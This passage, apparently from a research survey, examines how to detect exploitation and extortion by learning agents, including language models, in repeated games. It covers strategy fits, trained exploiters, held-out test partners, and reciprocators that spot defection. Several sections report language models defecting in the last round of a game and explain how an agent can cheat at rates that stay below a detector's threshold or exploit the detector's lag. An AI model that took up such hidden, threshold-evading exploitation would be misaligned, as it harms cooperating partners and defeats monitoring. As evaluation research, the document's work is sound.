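Neither the error nor χ is enough to identify extortion by itself, because an agent that always defects has a small error and one that chooses moves by coin toss has a large χ. The method also misses the crudest exploiter, an agent that always defects. It exploits an unconditional cooperator in every round, but this isn't extortion, because it gives a partner no reason to cooperate. An observer can easily detect that agent from the payoffs, so the two approaches complement each other.

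A similar fit works on learning agents. Meulemans and colleagues took the policies that their agents had learned for shaping naive learners and looked for the closest extortionate strategy. Unlike random policies, the learned policies were close to an extortionate one. The researchers did not expect an exact match, because their agents maximised reward over the partner's whole course of learning, whereas Press and Dyson's extorters are built for a partner's final behaviour. The researchers could also read the probabilities from the policy, which an outside observer would have to estimate from play.

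### Extortion in a tournament

Knight and colleagues first checked their method on strategies whose χ they knew. They repeated each 2,000-round match 60 times. For extorters with a true χ of 2, 3 and 4, they measured values of 1.998, 3.002 and 4.000.

They then applied it to a tournament of 204 strategies, including some of the trained ones from Harper and colleagues' earlier study.

| Strategy | Rank by score | Average per round | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection | Average error | Median χ |
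|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained strategy | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Extort-2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% | 0.06 | −2.9 |

Extort-2 beat most of its partners but finished near the bottom because so many of its matches ended in mutual defection. A strategy can therefore be designed to extort its partners and still rarely succeed.

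The trained strategies at the top were more selective. They cooperated with one another and had high average errors, but their errors fell against weaker strategies. Knight and colleagues conclude that these strategies extort weak partners and cooperate with strong ones. The winner would look like a cooperator from its median χ of 0.06 alone, so an observer has to calculate the scores separately for each partner to find selective exploitation.

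Some of those low errors may reflect mutual defection rather than extortion. The top strategies often ended up in mutual defection against the weakest strategies, and an agent that always defects also has a low error. A low error for a pairing is evidence of extortion only if χ is above 1 and the payoffs show that the agent gained.

Selective extortion didn't hurt the strategies that used it. When Knight and colleagues simulated a population in which successful strategies spread, the tournament's two highest scorers ended with the largest shares. Pure extorters do badly in such populations because they earn little from each other, a problem that selective extorters avoid.

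### When the record is silent

The fit needs all four probabilities, but some outcomes may never occur. If a partner always cooperates, the record contains no responses by the agent to a defection, so p_CD and p_DD are missing. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the agent's overall rate of cooperation.

This method works badly when extortion yields its highest payoff. Against an unconditional cooperator, Extort-2 cooperates 75% of the time, so both missing values become 75%. The error rises to 0.58 and χ falls to 1.2. The method therefore comes close to classifying Extort-2 as non-extortionate, even though it is taking the larger share of the gains. This may help explain why Extort-2's errors in the tournament were near zero against most partners and much higher against a few.

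Omitting the missing values leaves only two probabilities, p_CC and p_DC, for fitting two unknowns, a and b. The fit gives the correct χ of 2, but its error would be zero for almost any pair of probabilities, so it can no longer test whether the agent is an extorter.

A match in which nobody defects gives even less information about a strategy. The record contains only mutual cooperation, and filling in the missing probabilities makes tit-for-tat look like an unconditional cooperator. Tit-for-tat has an error of 0 when all its probabilities are known, but it averaged 0.77 in the tournament.

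Harper and colleagues trained a much more dangerous agent, which keeps defecting after a single accidental defection. When all its probabilities are known, it has an error of only 0.07 and a χ of 16, but in a match without mistakes, it too would score exactly like an unconditional cooperator.

Occasional mistakes produce the missing outcomes, so Knight and colleagues suggest measuring strategies in a noisy environment. But measuring how an agent responds to rare outcomes requires long records. If a cooperative partner defects by mistake in 5% of rounds, 100 rounds will contain only about five responses to a defection.

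Short records are a problem even when every outcome occurs. In the 20-round example, chance variation alone would give a genuine Extort-2 an average error of about 0.04. With 200 rounds, this would fall to about 0.004. Knight and colleagues found that some strategies were recognisable after about 10 rounds, while others would take much longer.

Detection also requires choosing how small an error counts as suspicious. A cut-off of 0.05 would correctly flag the 20-round example (0.0425) and exclude an agent that always defects (0.059). It would also exclude ZD-SET-2 (0.066), which Knight and colleagues class as generous despite its χ of 2.4. These margins are narrow, and by a rough calculation the same cut-off would miss Extort-2 in about a quarter of 20-round records like this one. A looser cut-off would catch Extort-2 more often but would also wrongly flag more strategies that aren't extortionate.

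The threshold for χ also needs a margin. If tit-for-tat plays the wrong move 5% of the time, its χ rises from 1 to 1.06 and its error stays below 0.01, so applying the rule strictly would classify it as an extorter.

All of this assumes the agent's strategy stays the same. If the agent is learning, a long record mixes several strategies and may describe none of them. Splitting the record into shorter periods reduces the mixing but leaves fewer observations in each.

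### What these measures find in language models

Several studies estimate similar probabilities for language models, although nobody seems to have run the full extortion fit on them yet. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe each model's play by its probability of cooperating after each of the four outcomes, which they call a "strategic fingerprint". They found Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku the most forgiving of the models they compared. It was unusually likely to return to cooperation, both after a partner defected on it and after it successfully defected on a partner. The second tendency, a high p_DC, distinguishes occasional defection from sustained exploitation.

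The almost 32,000 recorded moves are less informative than their number suggests because the matches were short. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, three quarters of matches ended after one move and gave no evidence of how a model responds to its partner. Researchers can pool many short matches to get enough observations, but if they also pool different partners, a model that cheats only the weak ones will look moderately cooperative towards everyone.

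*CoopEval* (2026) reports how often models choose each action after each action by the other player, in four games that include the prisoner's dilemma and the traveller's dilemma. These frequencies don't account for the model's own last move, which can hide differences between strategies. Against an unconditional cooperator, Extort-2 cooperates 75% of the time, and so does a player that cooperates at random with 75% probability. Telling them apart requires separate counts for each combination of both players' last moves, because Extort-2 cooperates far more often after its own cooperation than after its own defection.

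Another approach is to compare a model with known strategies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* maps each model's behaviour alongside 13 fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and one that defects first and then copies its partner. None of the 13 is an extorter, so a model that extorted its partners would appear somewhere between these strategies, with none close enough to identify it.

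Xie and colleagues use a broader set of behavioural indicators in M3-Bench. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, they record how often a model defects on a cooperator. In the ten-round version, they record its rates of cooperation, retaliation and forgiveness, how often it switches moves, and whether it defects at the end.

The last indicator provides information that the four probabilities don't. Suppose both players cooperate for nine rounds and the agent defects in the tenth and last. The agent cooperated after eight of the nine rounds of mutual cooperation, so p_CC is 8/9, the same as Extort-2's. The probability doesn't show that the only defection came when the partner could no longer respond.

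Averaging scores over a whole game can also hide a late defection. In the game where Kimi K2 Thinking cooperated for nine rounds before defecting, its behaviour score was 95 out of 100 in the first three rounds, 93 in the next six and 12 in the last. Its average over all ten rounds was about 86, so the agent would look cooperative from the average alone.

Last-round defection also takes many games to measure, because each game gives only one observation. Xie and colleagues played 50 games for each pairing and condition, and report that the standard errors of their behavioural rates fell below 0.01 after about 30. For last-round defection in a single pairing, the standard error can be that small only if a model almost always or almost never defects. If it defects at the end of half its games, the standard error is still about 0.07 after 50 games, and the true rate could plausibly be from about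 36% to 64%.

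## Testing agents against chosen partners and trained exploiters

A record of play covers only the situations that came up, and those depend heavily on the partner. An agent that meets only retaliators has good reason to cooperate, so its record looks the same whether or not it would cheat a partner that never retaliates.

Lee and colleagues' DUOS, a learning rule that adjusts an agent's policy after every 20-round match, appears cooperative if it is tested only against copies of itself. When two copies played 50 matches with the standard payoffs, both cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. But when DUOS played a naive learner, the learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. If their moves were independent, DUOS was by then scoring about 4.4 points a round and the learner about 0.6.

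To test an agent for exploitation, the tester stops its training, has it play chosen partners, and records both players' payoffs with each one. Because the agent is no longer learning, any systematic difference in its behaviour across partners is a response to them.

### Exploiting and being exploited

To find out whether an agent exploits its partners, a tester needs partners that cooperate and don't retaliate. Testing whether the agent can be exploited requires a partner that plays whatever maximizes its own payoff. The table gives average payoffs per round, the agent's first, in a long game with each kind of partner.

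| Agent | With an unconditional cooperator | With a patient, best-responding partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Always defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperates at random, 60% | 3.8, 1.8 | 0.4, 3.4 |

An agent can exploit a cooperator, let a partner exploit it, do both, or do neither. Tit-for-tat does neither, while the random player does both. A good result on one test therefore doesn't predict the result on the other.

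A match has to be long enough for the agent to learn how its partner behaves. The language model described earlier cooperated with an unconditional cooperator for seven rounds before it began to defect, so a five-round test would have missed the defection.

Some agents exploit a cooperator only after an accidental defection, so the tester should also force an occasional defection. When one of the strategies that Harper and colleagues trained is forced to defect against a cooperator in round 10 of a 100-round match, it finishes with 482 points to the cooperator's 27. Without the forced defection, each scores 300.

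Freezing an agent's policy can hide exploitation if the agent normally keeps learning. Lee and colleagues replayed their matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, and the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS had won the learner's cooperation by changing its policy from match to match, so its final policy alone had little cooperation to exploit. For an agent that learns after deployment, the tester should freeze the learning rule and let the policy change. A language model with frozen weights still adapts to earlier text in a conversation, so the tester should start a new conversation for each partner.

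### Estimating what cooperation is worth

To recognise exploitation in a game like Gathering, where players collect apples and can fire at each other, the tester first has to find out what mutual cooperation would have earned. Leibo and colleagues developed an early method for estimating it from learned policies:

1. Choose a measure of conduct. For Gathering, they counted how often a player fired its beam, relative to the time when both players were in the game.
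2. Set two thresholds. Policies below the lower one count as cooperative and those above the higher one as defecting. Policies in between get no label.
3. Match the labelled policies with each other and average their payoffs. Two cooperative policies give R, two defecting policies give P, and mixed pairs give T and S.

In the Gathering experiment, the researchers grouped policies by the conditions in which the agents had trained. Agents learned to fire less when apples were plentiful or removals after a hit were brief, and to fire often when apples were scarce and removals were long. The researchers repeatedly drew policies from these peaceful and aggressive groups and had them play 1,000-step episodes until the average payoffs settled.

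Most versions of Gathering that turned out to be social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player that meets an aggressive one never gets that time, which is why the payoff for mutual aggression (P) is higher than the payoff for being peaceful against an aggressive player (S).

These estimates give a tester the baselines that the definition of exploitation requires, but the labels are less reliable than the payoffs. A player that fires only at those who fired first would look peaceful in one group and aggressive in another, even though its policy is the same.

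A payoff table also doesn't show how hard it is to learn to cooperate or defect. Leibo and colleagues compared Gathering with Wolfpack, in which two wolves earn more if they catch their prey together. Both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering, where hitting a rival takes skill, but less in Wolfpack, where wolves have to coordinate to cooperate.

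### Three scores for a strategy

Lerer and Peysakhovich went on to score individual strategies by matching them with standard partners. For Coins, they trained a cooperative policy, C, by rewarding each player for the pair's total points, and a selfish policy, D, by rewarding each player for its own. Write S₁(X, Y) for the average points of a player that uses strategy X against a partner that uses Y, and S₂(X, Y) for the partner's points. The scores are

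SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X)

Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D)

IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D)

SelfMatch is what a strategy earns with a copy of itself. Safety is what it earns against a defector minus what another defector would have earned in its place, so a large negative number means the defector exploits it badly. IncentC is how much more a partner earns by cooperating with the strategy than by defecting against it. The table shows results for fixed-length games, averaged over 1,000 games per pairing. The last column, from the same tournament, shows how each strategy played against C.

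| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC | Points with C (own, C's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperation (C) | 68 | −58 | −41 | 68, 68 |
| Selfish play (D) | 2 | 0 | −58 | 109, −56 |
| Reciprocator | 63 | −16 | 33 | 69, 65 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 | 109, −56 |

Two pure cooperators earn 68 points each. Against D, a pure cooperator earns −56 points, while another D player would earn 2, so the cooperator's Safety is −58. A pure cooperator's partner can earn 68 points by cooperating or 109 by taking every coin. The partner therefore gains 41 points by cheating, so the cooperator's IncentC is −41.

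The reciprocator, which keeps a running total of what its partner gains by deviating, earns 63 with a copy of itself. That is 5 points less than pure cooperation earns, which suggests that the copies sometimes punish each other by mistake. Its Safety is −16 because it starts by cooperating and returns to cooperation after each punishment, giving a partner that plays D new chances to take its coins. A partner earns 65 by cooperating with it and 32 by playing D, so its IncentC is 33. It is the only one of the four strategies that makes cooperation the better choice for its partner.

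The last column is useful because none of the three scores directly measures whether a strategy exploits a cooperator. Grim trigger is meant to punish only defectors, but it took as much from C as D did. It treated any move that its own cooperative policy would not have made as a defection, and never forgave it. The reciprocator earned 1 point more from C than another C player would have, and C lost 3.

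IncentC also considers only two ways for the partner to behave. Its value is a reassuring 0.4 for the version of tit-for-tat described earlier that forgives 40% of defections, even though a partner can do better by alternating between cooperation and defection than by always cooperating.

### Training an exploiter

A tester can train a partner to exploit the agent instead of guessing which partner might succeed. The tester freezes the agent, pairs it with a new learner, and rewards the learner only for its own payoff. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) explains that the learner then has an ordinary single-agent problem, because the agent no longer changes, and that a small neural network is enough. That study trained exploiters against Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a three-player version, the exploiters won about 1 unit a round from an early version of Solly but only about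 0.25 from more fully trained ones.

Lerer and Peysakhovich ran this test in Coins with three frozen "teachers". The learner learned to cheat the cooperative teacher and to cooperate with the reciprocator. With the selfish teacher, it also learned to take every coin, but much more slowly, because the teacher usually reached the coins first. A tester who stopped that run early might have mistaken slow learning for restraint. Piche and colleagues ran the same test on language models, training learners against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B and against their own reciprocating agents.

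The tester should record what the frozen agent loses as well as what the exploiter gains. These amounts are equal in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but they can be very different in a social dilemma. For example, when the alternating partner plays against the forgiving player, the forgiving player loses nine times what the partner gains. Lee and colleagues therefore had to choose between the two measures when they trained exploiters against DUOS, and they scored each exploiter by how much DUOS lost.

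A tester can also search for a best response without training a network. Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) did this with Monte Carlo tree search in *Best Response Shaping*. Before each move, the searching player simulates many continuations of the game against the frozen agent and picks the move that leads to the best results. They tested agents trained by two methods, POLA and Best Response Shaping (BRS), in a 50-step version of Coins. POLA refines LOLA and, like LOLA, looks only a few learning steps ahead. BRS trains an agent against a "detective", a network that has learned to approximate the best reply to whatever agent it faces.

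| Partner | POLA agent | BRS agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Earns −0.03 | Earns −0.11 |
| A copy of itself | Earns 0.23 | Earns 0.33 |
| Tree search | The search profits by defecting | The search cooperates |

For comparison, an unconditional cooperator earned −0.31 against the defector and 0.34 with another cooperator. POLA agents retaliated against the simple defector more strongly than BRS agents did, so POLA looked safer in that test. Tree search reversed the ranking because it found a profitable way to cheat the POLA agents but not the BRS agents. These results come from three training runs for BRS and six for POLA.

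Training an agent to withstand a best responder can also make it an exploiter. When Aghajohari and colleagues trained BRS agents only in this way, the agents learned policies resembling extortion. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, they defected in the first round and then copied their partner. A rational partner accepts this, because cooperating in the first round is the only way to get cooperation in the second. The agent gets T in the first round instead of R. But two such agents would defect on each other throughout the game. The researchers solved this by also training each agent with copies of itself, and the agents then learned ordinary tit-for-tat.

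### Why a score of zero can be bad news

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, define the exploitability of a set of strategies as the most that any one player could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Their prisoner's dilemma uses the standard payoffs divided by five, so their results are easy to convert. For a single round, they are:

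| Outcome | Best available change | Exploitability | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Either player defects and gets 5 instead of 3 | 2 | 6 |
| One defects | The cooperator defects and gets 1 instead of 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Both defect | None, since cooperating would pay 0 instead of 1 | 0 | 2 |

Mutual defection gets the best possible exploitability score, zero, but the lowest total payoff. In the repeated game, two patient tit-for-tat players also score zero, and they earn a combined 6 points a round. A tester therefore needs the players' payoffs to tell safe cooperation from mutual defection.

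In the single-round game, players can cooperate only if they accept some exploitability. Liu and colleagues calculate the highest total payoff for each level of exploitability. Suppose a shared coin toss decides which player defects and which cooperates. Each averages 2.5, and a player that ignored the coin and always defected would average 3. Accepting an exploitability of 0.5 therefore raises the total from 2 to 5. Reaching the maximum of 6 requires full cooperation and an exploitability of 2, so the last point of total payoff adds three times as much exploitability as the first three points together.

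### When the exploiter fails

A trained exploiter that succeeds proves the agent is exploitable, but if it fails, either the agent may be robust or the exploiter may be weak. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of games with very large numbers of agents, therefore treats the exploiter's gain as a lower bound on the true exploitability. It trained exploiters by three methods until further training changed their results by less than 1%, and reported the highest gain. The other two methods reached at least 94% of that gain.

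It is somewhat reassuring when different exploiters get similar results, but they might all miss the same weakness. M-FOS exploited LOLA only when Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, so a tester who had tried only PPO would have concluded that LOLA was safe.

Stronger exploiters can also change the conclusion about a whole group of agents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained PPO exploiters to convergence against agents for a two-player competitive game. The exploiters eventually beat every agent more than half the time, so none of the agents was close to an unbeatable policy. Win rate would be the wrong measure in a social dilemma, because a partner can outscore the agent and still earn less than it would have from mutual cooperation.

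Results against ready-made partners depend just as much on the choice of partner. In a tournament run by Lee and colleagues, DUOS had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma although it lost six of its eight matchups. In Chicken it averaged 1.52 points a round and came third. Without one entrant, Shaper, it would have averaged 1.81 and come first. Shaper had learned to drive straight and DUOS didn't yield, so the two mostly crashed. The final rankings alone don't show that one partner decided the winner, so testers should publish the results for each pairing.

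### An audit that described the game

A test of an agent also has to let the agent act. Pant and Yu audited 18 policies in Coopetition-Gym, a platform with 20 games that mix cooperation and competition. Players choose how much of their resources to contribute. In the audit, Pant and Yu set everyone's contribution to 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, then halved only one player's. They counted the change as exploitative if that player gained and the others lost.

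Every policy got the same number of exploitative results in a given game because the audit had fixed all the contributions in advance and the trained policies chose none of them. Pant and Yu recognise this and describe the result as a property of the games.

They ran a second audit, also with fixed actions, to see when defection benefits a player. One player contributed 50% of its resources and then stopped at a set point in the second half of the game, while the others kept contributing. None of these 504 tests was exploitative. Reducing the contribution gradually over the last fifth of the game succeeded in six of the 20 games, but the gain was never more than 0.41% of the normal return.

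Such an audit is useful preparation for testing agents, because not exploiting anyone in a game that never rewards exploitation isn't evidence of restraint. But to learn about the agent, the tester has to let its policy choose the actions and see how they change with different partners.

### Partners the agent hasn't met

If developers know which partners a test will use, they can train an agent to behave well with exactly those partners. Some evaluations therefore use held-out partners, which the developers don't see beforehand. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a widely used version for reinforcement-learning agents, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) extended it. During training, developers know the rules of each game but not which bots their agents will be tested with.

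The tests come in two modes. In resident mode, the agents under test form the majority and a few unfamiliar bots join them, which can reveal whether newcomers can exploit the group. In visitor mode, the bots form the majority. If they cooperate, this mode can reveal whether a visiting agent follows their conventions or exploits their cooperation.

The standard score isn't designed to detect exploitation, however. It averages the returns of the agents under test and leaves out the bots' returns. A visitor that exploits a cooperative population therefore scores higher than one that cooperates with it. Also publishing the bots' returns would show which visitors raised their scores by lowering those returns.

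*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that applied the same idea to language-model agents. Among other tasks, the agents haggled over prices, decided whether to join a strike, and negotiated an alliance between villages. All 25 teams had to use the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that none gained an advantage from access to a stronger one. They submitted only the code that managed the model's memory and prompts.

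To avoid rewarding exploitation, the organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding mutual gains. They also included some uncooperative partners to see whether agents would adapt. On a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest, the agents averaged 0.426 in the 14 held-out scenarios. They did worse in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

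Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios. Smith and colleagues see this as a possible sign that the teams had overfitted their agents to the scenarios they could see. If so, the practice scores overstated how well the agents cooperate with strangers.

The contest average is still a poor guide to exploitation because it combines scores from games with different kinds of background players, including naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators. The organisers would have to report scores separately for each kind of partner, along with the partners' own scores, to show which agents cheated only the altruists.

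## How a partner can detect exploitation during play

A partner has to detect exploitation from the current game alone, and early enough to respond, whereas a tester can freeze an agent, choose its partners and repeat a match a thousand times. Games like Coins and Gathering have no action labelled as defection, so a partner that reciprocates has to infer from the agent's behaviour whether it is cheating.

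### Comparing each move with a cooperative one

Lerer and Peysakhovich called their reciprocator approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. Before the match, it learns a cooperative policy and a selfish policy for each player. During the match, it judges the agent's moves by how much the agent gains from them:

1. It works out what the cooperative policy would have done in the agent's place. If the agent did the same, the move adds nothing to the agent's debit.
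2. If the moves differ, it simulates many continuations of the game. Half start with the agent's actual move and half with the cooperative one. After that first move, both players cooperate in every simulation.
3. It subtracts the agent's average reward in the second half from its average in the first. The difference is the debit for that move.
4. It adds the debit to a running total.
5. If the total passes a threshold, it plays selfishly for k rounds, then resets the total to zero and cooperates again. It chooses k so that the agent loses more than α times the total, where α is at least 1.

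The debit in step 3 is

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*)

where a is the agent's move, a* is the cooperative move, and Q is the agent's return if both players cooperate from then on.

Suppose an agent playing Coins moves left when the cooperative policy would have moved it up. If both routes reach the agent's own coin in the same number of steps, the debit is about zero. If moving left takes the reciprocator's coin, the agent gains an extra point, and the debit is about 1.

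A detector that compared actions instead of values would count moving left as a defection in both cases. Comparing values lets a reciprocator accept any route with the same result. The grim-trigger strategy in the Coins tournament described earlier compared actions, and two copies of it earned far less than two copies of amTFT. Some of that gap may come from grim trigger's permanent punishment, so a cleaner comparison would have given both strategies the same punishment.

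Simulating the game after every unexpected move takes a lot of computation. A neural network that estimates Q directly takes less, but even a small bias in its estimates adds up over many moves. Cooperative training also includes no theft, so the network's estimates are least reliable for the moves the partner most needs to detect. Lerer and Peysakhovich got a usable network by training it on a mixture of cooperative, selfish and random play.

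Unlike tit-for-tat, amTFT returns to cooperation after k rounds of punishment even if the agent is still defecting. To limit repeated cheating, Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest increasing α after each punishment.

### Using only its own reward

amTFT has to know the agent's rewards. Morri and colleagues designed a reciprocator that estimates its own losses instead, although it still has to see the agent's moves. It keeps a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a statistic that dates from the 1950s:

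G ← max(0, G + δ)

δ is the value the reciprocator would expect if the agent were cooperative, minus the value it expects after the agent's actual move. The reciprocator can't see the agent's policy, so it uses its own cooperative policy to model how a cooperative agent would play. When G passes a threshold, the reciprocator switches to a policy that tries to lower the agent's return. After a fixed number of steps, it resets G to zero and cooperates again.

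The floor at zero stops an agent from saving up credit by cooperating. Suppose the model cooperates 95% of the time, the payoffs are the standard ones, only the current round counts, and the threshold is 6. The reciprocator expects 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 points per round. Each defection by the agent gives the reciprocator nothing and adds 2.85 to G, while each cooperative move gives it 3 and subtracts 0.15. Without the floor, 100 rounds of cooperation would bring G down to −15, and the agent could then defect seven times without punishment. With the floor, the third defection in a row triggers punishment.

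A PPO partner learned to cooperate with the agent that could switch to punishment, although it had learned to exploit the same kind of agent when that agent always cooperated. The table shows the pair's joint payoff at the end of training in a prisoner's dilemma with T=4, R=3, P=1 and S=0.

| Game | Maximum | Two PPO agents | PPO with a pre-trained reciprocator | PPO with a reciprocator that is also learning |
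|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 ± 4 | 19.3 ± 1.7 | 16.8 ± 2.9 |

A joint payoff of 5.99 in the prisoner's dilemma is what the pair would get if one player defected in about one round out of 200, so almost no exploitation remained. By then the reciprocator cooperated nearly all the time. The result in the traveller's dilemma is less certain when both players are learning, because its margin of error overlaps with the margin for two PPO agents.

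Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, the game of picking apples and cleaning a river. PPO and the reciprocator earned a joint reward of 16, compared with 14 for two PPO agents and 18 for PPO with an agent that always cooperated. PPO did clean more when it faced punishment. But the reciprocator tried to zap it about 60,000 times during training, twice as often as the agent that always cooperated did, and a player that has just been zapped can't clean.

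Another possible reason is that the reciprocator uses its own policy as the model of a cooperative partner. If the players divide the work, a partner can behave very differently from the reciprocator and still be cooperating. The experiment was too small to determine the reason.

### Judging by results alone

Sometimes a reciprocator can't see the agent's moves at all. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studies a game in which two players fish from opposite sides of a lake and neither can see what the other catches. Young fish are worth 1 point, but if a player leaves them alone, they swim across and mature, and are then worth 3 points to the other player.

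Their reciprocator looks only at its own accumulated reward. It cooperates as long as its average stays above

(1 − α) × (average with a cooperator) + α × (average with a defector)

where α now sets how lenient it is. In the fishing game, this quickly limited its losses to defectors and maintained cooperation with cooperators.

Judging a partner by results takes little computation, but it is slow to detect exploitation when losses are rare and large. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this in a version of Pong where scoring earns a player 1 point and makes the other player lose 2. They then changed the loss to 20 points with a probability of one in ten, which kept the average loss at 2. In this riskier version, the results-based reciprocator earned 12.2 points less against a selfish player than another selfish player would have. amTFT earned only 3.1 points less, because it judges a move by its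 expected effect and doesn't have to wait for the loss. In the ordinary version, the two methods did about equally well.

Judging a partner by results can also mean blaming one who acted fairly. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a person who divides money by choosing which of two dice to roll, one of which usually gives a fair split. Someone judging by results would blame that person for an unlucky roll even if they had chosen the fair die.

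### How much cheating fits under a threshold

Any detector that waits for evidence allows some exploitation before it responds. Suppose a reciprocator counts its losses under the standard payoffs. It loses 3 points each time the agent defects and starts to punish when the count exceeds 6, so the third defection triggers punishment. By then the agent has gained 6 points, 2 from each defection. The agent loses 2 points in each round of punishment. Without discounting, three rounds only cancel the gain, so the punishment must last at least four rounds to deter cheating.

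Lowering the threshold would catch the agent sooner, but it would also make the reciprocator more likely to punish accidental defections. If an honest agent defects by mistake in 5% of rounds, the reciprocator wrongly punishes it after its third mistake, which comes after about 60 rounds on average. Raising the threshold to 30 delays this false alarm until the eleventh mistake, after about 220 rounds. However, an agent that defects deliberately can then also do so eleven times, gaining 22 points, and the punishment has to last at least 12 rounds.

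The reciprocator can reduce false alarms by letting the count fall when the agent cooperates, as the CUSUM does. But this also lets the agent defect at a low rate without being detected. With the figures used earlier, a defection adds 2.85 to the count and 19 cooperative rounds remove the same amount. An agent that defects exactly once every 20 rounds therefore never reaches the threshold, and gains an average of 0.1 points per round. The results-based detector also misses infrequent defection. With α at 0.1, its threshold is 2.7 points per round, so an agent that defects in just under 10% of rounds can earn almost 3.2 points per round without being punished.

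A learner can find this slack without any information about the threshold, because unpunished defections raise its reward and punished ones lower it. Training can therefore settle near the highest defection rate that the reciprocator tolerates.

Statisticians face the same trade-off when they monitor data for a change. In an example from the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a CUSUM with a threshold of 2 took 60 observations to detect a change. Halving the threshold made detection much faster but caused a false alarm at observation 112.

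*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound on the average time to a false alarm for the standard CUSUM, which adds up the logarithm of how much more likely each observation is after the change than before it. With a threshold of h, the bound is eʰ rounds, so a threshold of 6.9 gives an average of at least about 1,000 rounds between false alarms. Detection takes longer if the behaviour before and after the change is similar.

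The next table applies this to an agent that at first defects only by mistake, in 5% of rounds, and then begins to cheat. The figures are approximate and assume that the reciprocator knows both defection rates and cooperates until the alarm.

| New defection rate | Rounds until detection | Agent's extra gain by then |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30 | 12 points |
| 10% | 300 | 30 points |

The subtler cheat gains less per round than the more obvious one but more in total, because its behaviour is hard to tell from honest mistakes. To deter it, the reciprocator would have to punish it for more than 15 rounds, compared with just over 6 for the more obvious cheat.

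### Training a network to recognise cooperation

A reciprocator can learn to recognise cooperative play instead of adding up gains or losses. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) trained a cooperative policy and a selfish one, recorded both in play, and labelled the cooperative recordings 1 and the selfish ones 0. They then trained a neural network with a memory to predict the label from a sequence of game images. The network also learned to reconstruct the images, which helped it find useful features.

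Wang and colleagues tested the network on behaviour between the two extremes by mixing the policies in different proportions. The network's estimates rose almost linearly with the true share of the cooperative policy, even though it had trained only on the extremes. It needed three to eight images in a simple fruit-collecting game and 40 to 70 in Gathering, where the main clue was how often the agent fired its beam.

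The reciprocator then cooperates slightly more than it estimates the agent does. When two such players both started by defecting, these small concessions brought them to full cooperation. But an agent can also exploit the concessions. Suppose the reciprocator cooperates 5 percentage points more often than the agent in the standard prisoner's dilemma. The agent then does best by cooperating at a steady rate of 95%. The reciprocator responds with full cooperation, so the agent's average payoff is 3.1 and the reciprocator's is 2.85.

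The estimates can also be out of date. In Gathering, the reciprocator moved only 2% of the way towards each new estimate, to avoid overreacting to errors. If a cooperative agent suddenly turned selfish, the reciprocator would need about 34 updates to move halfway to the new level, even with perfect estimates. Wang and colleagues found that detection became less accurate when the other player switched policies quickly. An agent could exploit this delay by cooperating until the reciprocator cooperates in return, then defecting until the reciprocator adjusts.

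A network that trains on labelled examples may also miss forms of cheating that aren't in those examples. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) avoid labels by training a network to predict which of the other player's actions would most reduce the reciprocator's own reward. The reciprocator can then give up some of its reward to fine the other player, with larger fines for more harmful actions. In Coins, two such players earned a joint reward of 24.6. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained network with an untrained one, the players could still issue fines but couldn't recognise harm, and their joint reward fell to 0.01.

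The reciprocator also punishes less often if punishment isn't reducing defections. It then avoids giving up payoff to impose fines that have no effect, but this benefits an agent that keeps defecting, because that agent eventually faces fewer fines.

### Testing whether a partner is learning to cooperate

An agent that is still learning may defect because it hasn't yet learned to cooperate. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, therefore test the agent's learning process instead of individual moves. Their method, learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), fits two models to the agent's recent moves. One assumes that the agent is learning to maximise the players' joint reward while exploring at some unknown rate. The other is a flexible network that can fit any pattern of play. If the flexible model fits clearly better, L-TFT classifies the agent as not learning to cooperate and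 plays the next 20-round game to minimise the agent's reward.

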